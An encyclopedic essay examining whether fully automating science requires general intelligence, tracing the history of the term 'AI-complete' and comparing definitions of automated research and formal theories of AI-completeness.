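# Is Fully Automating Science an AI-Complete Problem?

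## What the claim says and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an AI-complete problem is one whose solution would require, or amount to, building a machine with general, human-level intelligence. Researchers have applied the term to translation, vision and many other problems, but people disagree about whether it applies to science. Some think only a general intelligence could do all of research, from choosing a question to judging the value of an answer. Others think research is a large but limited collection of skills, and that engineers can build a machine for each skill and have the machines together do the whole job.

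Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or set of systems, that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers also use other definitions, and the choice of definition affects the answer. Science is fully automated when no necessary step is left to a person.

That is a much higher bar than automating most steps. Adam, a laboratory robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, produced knowledge that no person had given it. But as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, people had engineered its model of the organism, its assays, its hardware and the space of hypotheses it searched. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that pair a generator of candidate solutions with an automatic scorer, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, but a person still had to formulate the problem and supply the scorer. Both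 sides can accept that this kind of automation works, but they disagree about the steps that people still had to do.

### The model for the word

"AI-complete" copies a term from computer science, "NP-complete", and it is hard to see what the copy was supposed to mean without the original.

A university might need to fit its exams into ten time slots so that no student has two exams at once. A computer can check a finished timetable quickly by going through the students and looking for clashes. Finding a timetable can be very slow, because the number of possible timetables grows exponentially as exams are added and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A method counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check fast in this sense.

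We can turn the exam problem into a colouring problem by drawing a dot for every exam and a line between two dots whenever some student sits both exams. The task is then to colour the dots with ten colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Each colour stands for a time slot, so a correct colouring is a timetable without clashes, and a fast method for colouring would also give a fast method for scheduling exams. A translation like this, from any case of one problem into a case of another, is called a reduction. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

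In 1972 the computer scientist Richard Karp proved that 21 well-known problems have this property. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) used Karp's list as the model for a similar effort in AI, with formal definitions. The people who first borrowed the word "complete" for AI kept the idea that solving one of certain hard problems would make the others solvable too, but they didn't prove it.

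### From Montalvo to the Jargon File

In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper he first presented in 1988, Mallery (1994) credits Fanya S. Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete". Montalvo worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her entry in the archive of the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH, *Fanya S. Montalvo*, lists a 1979 paper on human vision and a 1986 panel on where AI and graphics meet. Vision later became a stock example of an AI-complete problem.

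John Mallery, a political scientist at MIT's AI laboratory, used the term "AI-complete" to describe a practical problem in his field. Political scientists were using computers to count words in speeches and documents. Counting could show which values a text was concerned with, but not the writer's position on them. To identify that position, a computer would have to understand the text. Mallery called understanding natural language AI-complete, meaning that it was equivalent in difficulty to "solving the central AI problem", which he described as making computers as intelligent as people. He thought a full solution might be quite distant.

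He did not conclude that work on the problem was pointless. His group's program, RELATUS, had already analysed more than a hundred pages of accounts written by people playing a bargaining game, though the accounts had to be in highly restricted, literal English. So even in this early use, the term applied to the unrestricted problem, and a restricted version could be solved while the full one remained unsolved. Similarly, Adam automates a restricted version of science, while a machine that needs no scientist would have to handle the unrestricted one.

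The limits of 1980s AI made the idea plausible. The best-known programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. As Mallery described them, they worked in narrow, closed parts of a subject and failed abruptly when a task went beyond what the programmers had foreseen. They could not learn to handle such tasks, and they had no common sense. Anyone who watched them fail could reasonably suspect that the same ability was missing each time.

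Erik Mueller had used the term "AI-complete" in print a little earlier, in a 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, about programs that daydream. He called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem", which suggests that the term was already in circulation. He added that whoever could solve any one problem in AI could solve all the others. Taken literally, that is too strong, because chess was a problem in AI and the programs that beat every human champion can do little else. Yampolskiy explains that chess does not qualify as AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can hold only limited information, so nobody can translate an arbitrary question into a chess problem. Mueller presumably meant that solving any one AI-complete problem would solve the others.

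The definition of "AI-complete" that spread came from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. A version of the glossary became the main text of *The New Hacker's Dictionary* in 1991, according to The Jargon File's *Revision History*. The 1991 entry, which Yampolskiy reprints, covers problems whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, and describes them as "just too hard". Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a person and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person.

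The entry's only argument, in its last sentence, is that vision and language "may appear to be modular" but all attempts so far to solve them have failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seem to need. A problem is modular if engineers could split it into parts and solve the parts separately. The compilers considered that possibility and rejected it because of past failures. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, the later online edition, repeats the argument but changes the date in the sentence from 1991 to 2003. The date needs updating because a single success can undo an argument based on past failures.

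Since no proof was required, writers applied the label to many kinds of problems. Yampolskiy gathered fifteen candidates from earlier writers, including machine translation, foreign policy, dreaming, and managing changes to biomedical vocabularies. Science is not on the list, but "problem solving" is, and one could argue that it includes science. The term is still used loosely. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating AGI, but adds that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem feels.

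### Two claims in one word

"Presupposes" and "equivalent to" do not mean the same thing. Applied to science, the word "AI-complete" runs together two claims:

- Necessity: no system that lacks general intelligence could fully automate science.
- Sufficiency: a system that fully automated science would thereby have general intelligence, or would soon produce it.

Suppose that engineers build several hundred systems, each for one kind of scientific task. One proposes hypotheses in immunology, another designs particle detectors, another looks for errors in proofs, and together they do every step of research in every field without a person. Suppose also that the collection cannot do anything else, such as run a shop or teach a child to read. It would not be AGI, because it would not match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and the necessity claim would be false.

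But AI research is also a science, so the collection does that too. If people could eventually work out how to build AGI, the collection presumably could as well, and in that case the sufficiency claim is true. The example shows that someone can reject the necessity claim and still expect automated science to lead to AGI, though it leaves open the disputed question of whether such a collection could exist.

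The reverse combination is inconsistent, at least on a strict reading. If only general intelligence can do all of science, then anything that does all of science has general intelligence, and the "thereby" half of the sufficiency claim follows.

Whether AGI would be enough to automate science is a separate question, though it is easy to confuse with both. It might not be enough. Most people have general intelligence, but most could not design a particle detector. Similarly, a machine could match people on nearly all cognitive tasks but fall short on the few that some branch of physics depends on. So even if the necessity claim is true, AGI could arrive with science only partly automated.

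Early writers moved between these claims without much care. In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes from a 1992 encyclopedia article on AI, Stuart Shapiro wrote both that general intelligence may be needed to interpret an image and that correct interpretation implies general intelligence. He also argued that because understanding natural language requires encyclopedic knowledge, a complete language system will also be a complete intelligent system. But the premise shows only that such a system would know a great deal. The conclusion needs the further premise that a system which knows that much, and can talk about it, can also do everything else that minds do. An argument about science that starts from how much a scientist has to know would need the same extra premise.

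For science, most of the disagreement is about necessity. The "soon produce" half of the sufficiency claim nearly follows from the word "full", since fully automating science includes automating the science of AI. It still assumes, for instance, that AGI is possible and that someone sets the machines to work on it, but people on both sides could accept those assumptions.

### The two views of science

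Those who accept the necessity claim hold the generality view. In its strongest form, the view is that research has no fixed list of skills, and nobody can say in advance which ones the next problem will require. A chemist may have to notice that a colleague's result is too clean, guess that a supplier has changed a reagent, or remember a piece of mathematics from another field that fits the data. A machine that lacks one of these skills may get far without it, but on this view it will eventually need a person's help, and then the automation is not full. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended a version of this view in 2025. They looked at the tasks that make up researchers' jobs and argued that a machine able to do all of them would need very broad abilities.

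*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper, argues that problem selection drifts towards what is easy to measure, that the texts models learn from leave out tacit knowledge and records of failure, that training models on people's preferences narrows the range of ideas they produce, and that current scientific benchmarks are not valid tests. It recommends keeping AI as a collaborator, with humans doing at least one part of the work, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results. These criticisms of today's AI scientists fit the generality view, but they don't establish the necessity claim. For example, the missing records of failed experiments are a gap in the data. If laboratories published their failures, a system trained on them might choose better experiments without getting any better at unrelated tasks such as running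 a shop.

The bounded-skills view is that the necessity claim is false. People bring a general mind to research because it is the only kind they have, which doesn't show that research needs one. Calculation also once took a human mind, and machines now do it without a general one. Reading the literature, proposing a hypothesis, designing an experiment and analysing the data each have inputs, outputs and some standard of success, so engineers can build and test a system for each task. The list of tasks may be very long, but it is finite. Eric Drexler, the best-known holder of this view, argued in 2019 that a growing set of specialised AI services could automate research and development without any one system being a general agent.

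Ross King, who led the work on Adam, has come to a position close to Drexler's. He writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that "the problem is integration", and no longer whether machines can perform the individual components of science.

Whether a set of bounded skills is enough to automate science depends on what integration involves. If it means passing the output of one system to the next in a sensible order, it is one more bounded skill, and bounded skills are still enough. But an odd reading in the final experiment may mean that the original question was badly posed. The system then needs a coordinator that can recognize this and knows enough about every stage to decide which one to reopen. A defender of the generality view will say that this coordinator needs general intelligence. The natural reply is that it could know everything about conducting research and still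 know nothing about unrelated subjects, such as tenants, so its intelligence need not be general.

King's hopes rest partly on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. He thinks engineers can use them to build systems far more general than Adam. That is compatible with the bounded-skills view, though the name fits less well. A system can be much more general than Adam and still fall well short of matching people at nearly everything, which is the level of generality that science needs under the necessity claim.

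Which view is right matters to forecasters. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed automated science and technology as a milestone in place of AGI, partly because it might turn out to be narrower. The substitution gains little if the generality view is correct, since any machine that passed the new milestone would already be an AGI. But if the bounded-skills view is correct, machines could take over research while still bad at much ordinary work, and a forecaster waiting for AGI would miss it.

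## What counts as fully automating science

The AI Scientist is a system that takes a computational project from idea to finished manuscript. Two 2026 surveys of automated research rate its autonomy on a scale from level 0 to level 4. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at level 2. The ratings differ because the surveys define the levels differently. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, level 4 means that a system's results feed back into its next step, as The AI Scientist's do. In *AutoResearch AI*, a system stays at level 2 as long as people have to judge whether its results are valid and new, as they still do for The AI Scientist.

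The claim that science is AI-complete depends on definitions in the same way. On a loose enough definition of full automation, it is already false that automating science requires general intelligence. The 2010 review *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes, under the heading "Towards the full automation of scientific discovery", a closed loop in which software forms hypotheses, robotic instruments test them and the software learns from the results. The robot scientist Adam did all of that in yeast genetics, and nobody thinks Adam had general intelligence. On a strict enough definition, the claim is trivially true. If "science" meant finding out anything that anyone might want to know, a machine that did all of it would have to be competent at nearly everything. The definitions worth arguing about lie between these two.

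### Fields, tasks and scientists

Fields differ in how easily a machine can check its own work. In mathematics a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and in computing a program runs or fails. *AutoResearch AI* finds that automation has gone furthest in these fields and less far in laboratory biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences, where experiments are slow, evidence comes in many forms and someone has to take responsibility for the consequences.

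Another reason the social sciences matter to the necessity claim is that they study ordinary human life. It is easier to imagine a collection of systems that does all of physics but cannot teach a child to read than one that also does education research but still cannot. In a reading trial, teachers would give the lessons, but the systems would have to notice that one teacher had quietly gone back to the old method and make a good guess about why. A machine that could do this for schools, shops, courts and marriages would know most of what AGI needs to know about people. One formal argument that science is AI-complete depends on counting psychology as a science. Leaving the social sciences out of the definition makes the bounded-skills view much easier to defend.

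A definition also has to specify which activities count. Counting only paper writing would be too narrow, but counting every task in a researcher's job would probably be too broad, because some of those tasks exist only because scientists are human. For example, the official American task list for medical scientists includes teaching doctors and students, but a laboratory with no people would not have to train new scientists to replace old ones. It makes more sense to count the activities that the science itself needs. Choosing the questions is the hard case among them.

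The definition also depends on whether AI has to replace individual scientists or the scientific community as a whole. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* accepts that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but argues that AI should be compared with science as a collective enterprise, which corrects its members' errors through peer review, replication and the risk to their reputations. That standard may require more than AGI. The world's scientists form a very large organisation, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

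However, the community is made of scientists. If a machine could do what a good scientist does, copies of it could presumably referee each other's papers and repeat each other's experiments. But the copies may share the same blind spots, so a mistake made by one may get past all the others. Using varied or very reliable machines could reduce this risk, and it is not obvious that those machines would need to do anything other than science.

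### Some progress or every result

Full automation leaves no necessary step to a person, but "necessary" can mean necessary for making any progress at all or necessary for reaching particular results. The difference is easiest to see in three milestones that Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, set out on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

- Adequacy: with no people at all, machines could still make some progress in a field, however slowly.
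- Parity: removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy: removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people the tractors would sit idle. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now adds nothing to a chess computer. Cotra sets her threshold for fully automated AI research somewhat beyond parity. She imagines the leading AI company firing its entire technical staff, and counts AI research as fully automated if the company's progress on the relevant benchmarks then slows by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary.

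If a step is necessary only when all research would stop without it, then adequacy is already full automation. The necessity claim would then be hard to believe, because machines that lacked some ability could drop the problems that needed it and work on others. They might go on making discoveries for decades and never solve a problem that a chemist with a good memory for mathematics would have solved in a week. A defender of the generality view would say that such machines had not automated science, and it seems fair to grant this. The necessity claim is therefore best read as a claim about coverage, that only general intelligence could reach all the results that people could reach. Cotra's threshold falls between adequacy and coverage. Machines could lack an ability completely and still pass if the lack reduced the speed of research by less than a quarter.

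An AI could match human scientists' results without working the way they do. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) set the goal of building AI Scientists capable of "autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries" and of winning a Nobel Prize by 2050. He uses the prize only as a symbol for the level of discovery he has in mind, and he leaves open whether the machines will be indistinguishable from the best human scientists or will practise an "alternative form" of science.

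The alternative Kitano describes is a search that ignores importance. Human scientists pick the hypotheses they expect to matter, but an AI Scientist could generate and test as many as possible, expecting a few to lead to discoveries. He argues that a major discovery sometimes depends on a series of minor ones that nobody would have thought worth making, so a search that always pursues the most promising result may stop before reaching the major one. If the broader search worked, a machine could match the results of human science without any sense of which questions are important, and the bounded-skills view would have one fewer difficult skill to account for.

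Kitano cites chess and Go as precedents, since massive computation beat methods that relied more on human knowledge in both games. But he also lists three ways science is harder. Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10^170, while the space of hypotheses is open-ended and may be infinite. The state of a Go board is exact, while scientific descriptions are often vague or wrong. And testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment. He proposes beginning with hypotheses of one form, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. This makes the search manageable, but it also means that a person has decided what kind of answer to look for, which is a large part of problem formulation. The machine can search exhaustively without judging what is important, but only after a person has used that judgment to choose what it searches.

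### The published definitions

Karnofsky's definition, published in 2021 on his blog Cold Takes, is among the widest. It covers AI that could take over "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He called this PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and allowed it to be one system or a collection. The definition covers engineering and all fields of science, and it must include choosing questions, since people do that now and progress needs it. He did not specify a method or an exact standard. He wrote that the systems could "essentially" automate these activities, but later in the post he described a set of AIs able to do everything in science and technology that had once required a human.

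He says almost in passing that PASTA might be narrower than AGI. He was arguing that AI could make this century uniquely important even without AGI, and he offered PASTA as a possible example of a less general technology that would be enough. He doesn't argue in the post that PASTA might be narrower, and his sketch of how developers could build it is consistent with both a narrow and a general system. In one part, separate AIs learn to write papers or criticise blueprints, and "manager" AIs allocate the work, which fits the bounded-skills view. In another part, AIs acquire generic human abilities such as learning from textbooks, and then learn science from textbooks as a student does. Those AIs would not be narrow in any useful sense, because they could learn any subject from a textbook.

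Kitano thinks an AI Scientist will probably be a constellation of software and hardware modules. AGI can also be a set of systems, so whether a definition allows a collection doesn't determine whether fully automating science is AI-complete.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define full automation for a single field, AI research and development. Their AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA) could do every task in the field, from formulating the questions to refining the finished system, and could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Because the definition covers only remote workers, it excludes manual work. The remaining work may be broader than it looks, because someone who wants to improve how an AI answers legal, medical or tax questions has to recognise a good answer.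 Companies can hire lawyers and doctors to judge the answers, but then people outside the research staff are doing a necessary part of the research.

The surveys of 2026 mostly don't define full automation as a single threshold. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that surveys have largely given up the division into automated and not automated in favour of ladders, such as one that runs from tool to analyst to scientist. A ladder is a good way to describe a particular system, but for AI-completeness only the top rung matters, and the top rungs are at very different heights:

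- In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, the highest level is "AI as Research Associate". The agent may work for days on its own, but the researcher arrives with at least a well-posed question and outlines the plan.
- *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open AI model for mathematics and search, has five levels. At level 4 the AI works independently within objectives that people have set. At level 5 it identifies the objectives too.
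- In *AutoResearch AI*, level 4 is research from end to end "without humans being structurally necessary for routine workflow closure". In plainer words, the AI formulates problems, carries out the studies, rejects weak directions and decides when a result is good enough to report. Institutions may still oversee and audit it.

Because of the word "routine", a system could arguably meet the last of these definitions if it handled every ordinary study and called for a person once a year. If the yearly call was necessary, though, the system would not have fully automated science. The generality view is mainly about the exceptions that could make the call necessary, such as an instrument that reads wrongly for a reason nobody has met before.

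*ZGCM-1* also rates its own work by task. By its ratings, the AI reached level 4 on running experiments and deploying the model, but on designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm it usually reached level 2 and at most level 3. So within one project the AI was most autonomous where people had already decided what to do. *Autonomous Research Agents* similarly distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgement, and the top levels differ mostly in who chooses the question.

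### Values and the choice of questions

Some writers think people must always choose the research questions. The computer scientist Chenhao Tan argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025) that science has no value in itself, and that what people study and what they count as a breakthrough reflect human values and needs. Since time, money and attention are limited, choosing a question also means deciding what matters, and Tan thinks people cannot delegate such choices to machines.

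If this is right, there is a step in science that no machine can take over. That would support the necessity claim only if the reason is that machines lack an ability the choice requires, and not if it is that people are entitled to keep the choice for themselves however able machines become.

Tan's own argument relies largely on the second reason. He allows that AI may become effective at making some of these choices, but objects that it could not be held accountable for them, however intelligent it became. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, are more explicit. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and even, for the sake of argument, that it understands human values perfectly. They still think people should decide which questions matter. They compare this to an election, where even a certain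 prediction of the winner by an AI would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that the people affected settle what is significant in science by deliberating about it.

The election analogy is convincing about authority, but it has no bearing on whether science is AI-complete. If only people may decide what science is for, then no machine, not even AGI, could fully automate science. That is different from saying that full automation requires AGI. It also relies on an odd use of "fully automate". A charity that decides to pay for malaria research has not done any of the research. If machines did everything that the scientists now do, most people would call the science automated, even if the charity still decided that malaria came first.

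Heidari and Mohseni also hold that one indispensable aim of science is human understanding, which people have to grasp for themselves and pass on. A machine cannot do this for them, just as nobody can learn French for someone else. If science has to produce human understanding, it cannot be fully automated, and once again AGI would not help. Most published definitions are based on discoveries instead. Heidari and Mohseni would still allow doctors to use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for over a century.

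A vote can't settle every part of choosing questions, though. Kitano considers "cure cancer" too abstract an instruction for an early AI Scientist, whereas finding a set of procedures that turns one given type of cell into another is difficult but definite. Someone has to get from the first kind of instruction to the second, which means predicting which of thousands of possible questions will lead anywhere. Tan includes this under selection, when he asks which directions show promise and which ones scientists should abandon. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King lists identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things human scientists still do better than machines. A definition that assigns these abilities to people describes only partial automation, because science still requires them.

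Values also come up in the middle of the work, where deciding is harder to separate from doing. Heidari and Mohseni mention the question of how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. Or suppose the charity's machines design a malaria vaccine that works but costs ten thousand dollars a dose. It meets the stated goal but is no use to anyone the charity wanted to help. If the machines have to ask a person about every such condition, the person is doing a necessary part of the research. If they don't, they must already know a good deal about how people live and what they will put up with. This is probably the best support the argument from values gives the generality view, but it is limited, because knowing what people want from a vaccine is still a long way from being able to do their jobs.

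### Testing the definitions

With the reserved decisions set aside, each definition can be tested by asking whether a system could meet it without general intelligence. The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions' wording and were not given by the people who wrote them.

| Definition | Does meeting it take general intelligence? | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop: results feed back into the next step | No | Adam did this within a small part of yeast genetics. |
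| Nobel Turing Challenge | Probably not | Every discovery could come from one field. The system must choose topics well and explain its findings, but only in that field. |
| Research without routine human involvement (level 4 in the *AutoResearch* scheme) | No for a single field; open for all of science | Rare exceptions can still go to a person. Over all fields, the exceptions may call for almost any ability. |
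| ASARA | Open | It covers one field and no manual work, but it includes choosing the questions, and AI research draws on whatever people use AI for. |
| PASTA | Open | It covers every field and every activity that progress needs. The answer depends on whether those activities form a limited set. |
| Supremacy in AI production | Close to yes | It takes in mining, chip factories, power plants and robots, as well as research. |

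The Nobel Turing verdict is based on breadth rather than difficulty. It may look too lenient because winning a Nobel Prize sounds harder than anything else in the table. But Kitano expects only some of AI Scientists' discoveries to be major ones, and does not expect AI Scientists to make all major discoveries. A machine could meet that goal by being better at molecular biology than any human has been, even if it could not do physics.

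The last row is there for contrast. Cotra applies her milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything involved in making and running AI systems. She thinks supremacy in production would require such a range of physical and scientific skills that AI systems would also beat people at practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome. This would leave out only a few abilities, such as comforting a friend. Someone who uses "science and technology" to mean the whole industrial system, rather than research alone, has therefore nearly assumed the generality view.

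### Changing the definition of AGI

These verdicts assume that AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Under other definitions of AGI, the verdicts can change even if the definition of automated science stays the same.

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as adaptation, including how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs to do so. He defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments, which requires autonomy, motives, a grasp of cause and effect, and a way to balance exploring for knowledge against acting on what it already knows. Bennett finds human-level performance across many tasks too ambiguous to be a good criterion because there are so many ways to measure it.

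Bennett's abstract has a shorter definition, "AGI as an artificial scientist". If that is what AGI is, science is AI-complete by definition, and we learn nothing about science from calling it so. A collection of systems that could do all of research but nothing else would count as AGI, whereas on the ordinary definition it would be the standard counterexample to the claim that science requires AGI. Bennett's more formal account is stricter, because it ranks one system as more adaptable than another only if it completes all the tasks the other completes and more. Human scientists also cook, drive and bring up children, so a machine that could do only research would not qualify. On this account, the claim that science requires AGI is no longer true by definition, and nobody has shown it to be true.

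The businessman Tianqiao Chen similarly holds that AI will be truly general only when it can discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports in *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI*. Without some requirement of breadth, this is a very low bar, since Adam discovered new knowledge about yeast.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) change the answer in the opposite direction. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, they answer yes. The four academics, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from roughly the ordinary definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, and the next is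 expert performance, such as solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs appear only in the highest, superhuman tier, which few people reach. They argue that language models had already met the two lower tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

If they are right that general intelligence already exists, then it is not enough to fully automate science, because that hasn't happened yet. It could still be necessary. But calling science AI-complete would no longer imply that automating it is out of reach, because engineers would already have built the general intelligence it requires.

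Fully automating science takes more than brilliance. Since the *Nature* piece appeared, AI systems have produced results that arguably belong in the highest tier, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers. Yet people still do a great deal of science. Part of the explanation is that the *Nature* argument compares AI with individual humans, and no individual human could take over all of science.

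In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the article's definition seems to shift. It begins with nearly all human cognitive tasks, but the article later treats the demand for tasks that involve a body as a bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour cannot be the criterion, since a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. If intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, a machine might do all of science unintelligently, and the necessity claim would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with research. This problem doesn't arise on the ordinary definition, because a table that matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks would count as AGI.

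The objection that bears most directly on science came from Will Conner, who suggested in the same comments that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them, which the models do not do. Chen and colleagues agree that current models do not form independent goals, but they deny that intelligence requires it. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when someone asks. Such an oracle could be generally intelligent in their sense even if the people who consult it choose every question. It would not be an AGI on Bennett's definition, which includes motives and agency. So a defender of the generality view can accept the *Nature* argument and still maintain that science requires Bennett's kind of general intelligence, which can decide for itself what to find out next.

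## Formal theory: turning other problems into scientific ones

People began using the term "AI-complete" without proofs like those behind "NP-complete". From 2003 onwards, a few computer scientists tried to define it exactly. Their examples came from conversation, vision and programming rather than science, but we can apply their definitions to science too.

In an early definition, Luis von Ahn and his colleagues, who worked on the puzzles that websites use to block bots, called a problem hard if some people could solve it, no existing program could, and AI researchers agreed that such a program would be difficult to find. As Yampolskiy remarks, this makes difficulty a matter of consensus. The definition therefore doesn't help with science, because researchers don't agree on how hard science is to automate.

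### Counting human and machine effort

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, measured a problem's difficulty by how much human help a computer needs to solve it. They started from the Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that theorists use to define what any computer can do, and added a person. The resulting human-assisted Turing machine does what it can by itself and passes the rest to the person as questions. They measured each method by a pair of quantities, how fast the human's effort grows and how fast the machine's effort grows as the problem gets larger.

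*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) gives an example in which it is useful to count human and machine work separately. Suppose that only a person can tell which of two groups a sample belongs to, but each sample has a measured value, and an unknown cut-off in that value separates the groups. Given a thousand samples, the person could classify every one. Alternatively, the machine could sort them by value and have the person classify the middle one. That settles half the list, so the person next classifies the middle sample of the remaining half, and after about ten classifications the whole list is settled. For *n* samples, the human effort falls from *n* to log *n*, but the machine needs *n* log *n* steps to sort them.

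Shahaf and Amir treated the Turing Test in the same way. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with this game. A human-assisted machine can pass by forwarding every remark to its helper, so *n* remarks take *n* human steps. If the helper has no memory, the machine has to send the whole conversation each time, first one remark, then two, then three, so its effort grows with the square of *n*. If we also count the helper's reading time, the human effort does too.

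On this measure, science is fully automated when the human half of the pair is zero for every scientific problem. The measure is a good guide to how much human labour a project still takes, but not to which abilities the machine lacks, because it counts questions without considering what answering them requires. For example, ten requests to label an image count the same as ten requests to judge whether the original question made sense.

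The human helper in this model also answers more readily than a real scientist would. Shahaf and Amir allowed for people who are sometimes wrong, who take longer to answer longer questions, or who do better when paid. But Crouser, Ottley and Chang point out that a person may want more information before answering, which the model doesn't allow for. For example, a chemist asked about an odd result would probably first ask what else the machine had tried.

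According to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, a summary of Amir's project, he believed that AI researchers had tried to solve the elements of hard problems in isolation and had missed the core computational issue. That is close to the generality view, but his measure doesn't depend on it. The pair of quantities would be the same whether engineers brought the human half down to zero with one general system or a thousand narrow ones.

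### The human oracle

Theorists call a helper of this kind an oracle. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes an oracle as an abstract black box that takes a question and returns the answer, usually in one step. Theorists use oracles to reason about how hard problems are, without having to explain how the oracles work.

Yampolskiy's human oracle takes in a string of text and returns another. He describes two versions. HumanBest can do anything that any human mind can do, and HumanAverage gives the average answer of all human minds. A computer may help the people inside only by converting data into a form they can take in, for example by playing a video file. Otherwise the oracle would get the credit for the computer's abilities as well as theirs. His definitions follow from this:

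- An AI problem is one that a human oracle can solve.
- An AI-complete problem is an AI problem into which a fast program can convert every other AI problem.
- An AI-hard problem is at least as hard as an AI-complete one. A fast program that could consult a solver for it could also solve some AI-complete problem. People may or may not be able to solve it themselves.

He then argues that the Turing Test is AI-complete. A human oracle can pass it, since it gives human answers by definition. Every problem a human oracle can solve is given as text and has a solution in text, so a judge can ask the problem as a question and expect the solution as the answer. A machine that always gave the expected answer would solve all of these problems.

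The argument is convincing for problems that nearly everyone can solve. It is weaker for the others, because a machine can pass as a person without seeming able to solve them. In Turing's 1950 paper, a player asked for a sonnet declines, saying that he never could write poetry. Most people asked to design a particle detector would decline too, so a machine could do the same without revealing that it is a machine. The proof therefore works if AI problems are the ones HumanAverage can solve, but not if they are the ones HumanBest can solve, because HumanBest has the abilities of every expert.

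The proof also needs a judge who may ask about anything people can do. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, observes that AI models can already appear human-like to ordinary people in conversation, but a casual chat is a much easier test.

Once one problem is known to be AI-complete, others can be shown to be AI-complete by reducing it to them. An oracle for answering questions can pass the Turing Test if a question may refer back to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought that without this condition, machines such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at a television quiz, could already handle question answering. An oracle for understanding speech can answer written questions, because ordinary software can read them aloud to it.

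Chess fails because it has too few positions to represent every remark in a conversation. There are very roughly 10^45 legal positions, enough to give a different one to every string of about thirty letters, and many remarks are longer than that. A bigger board would allow more positions, but the translator would also have to arrange the pieces so that the best move stood for a sensible reply. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without already understanding the remark.

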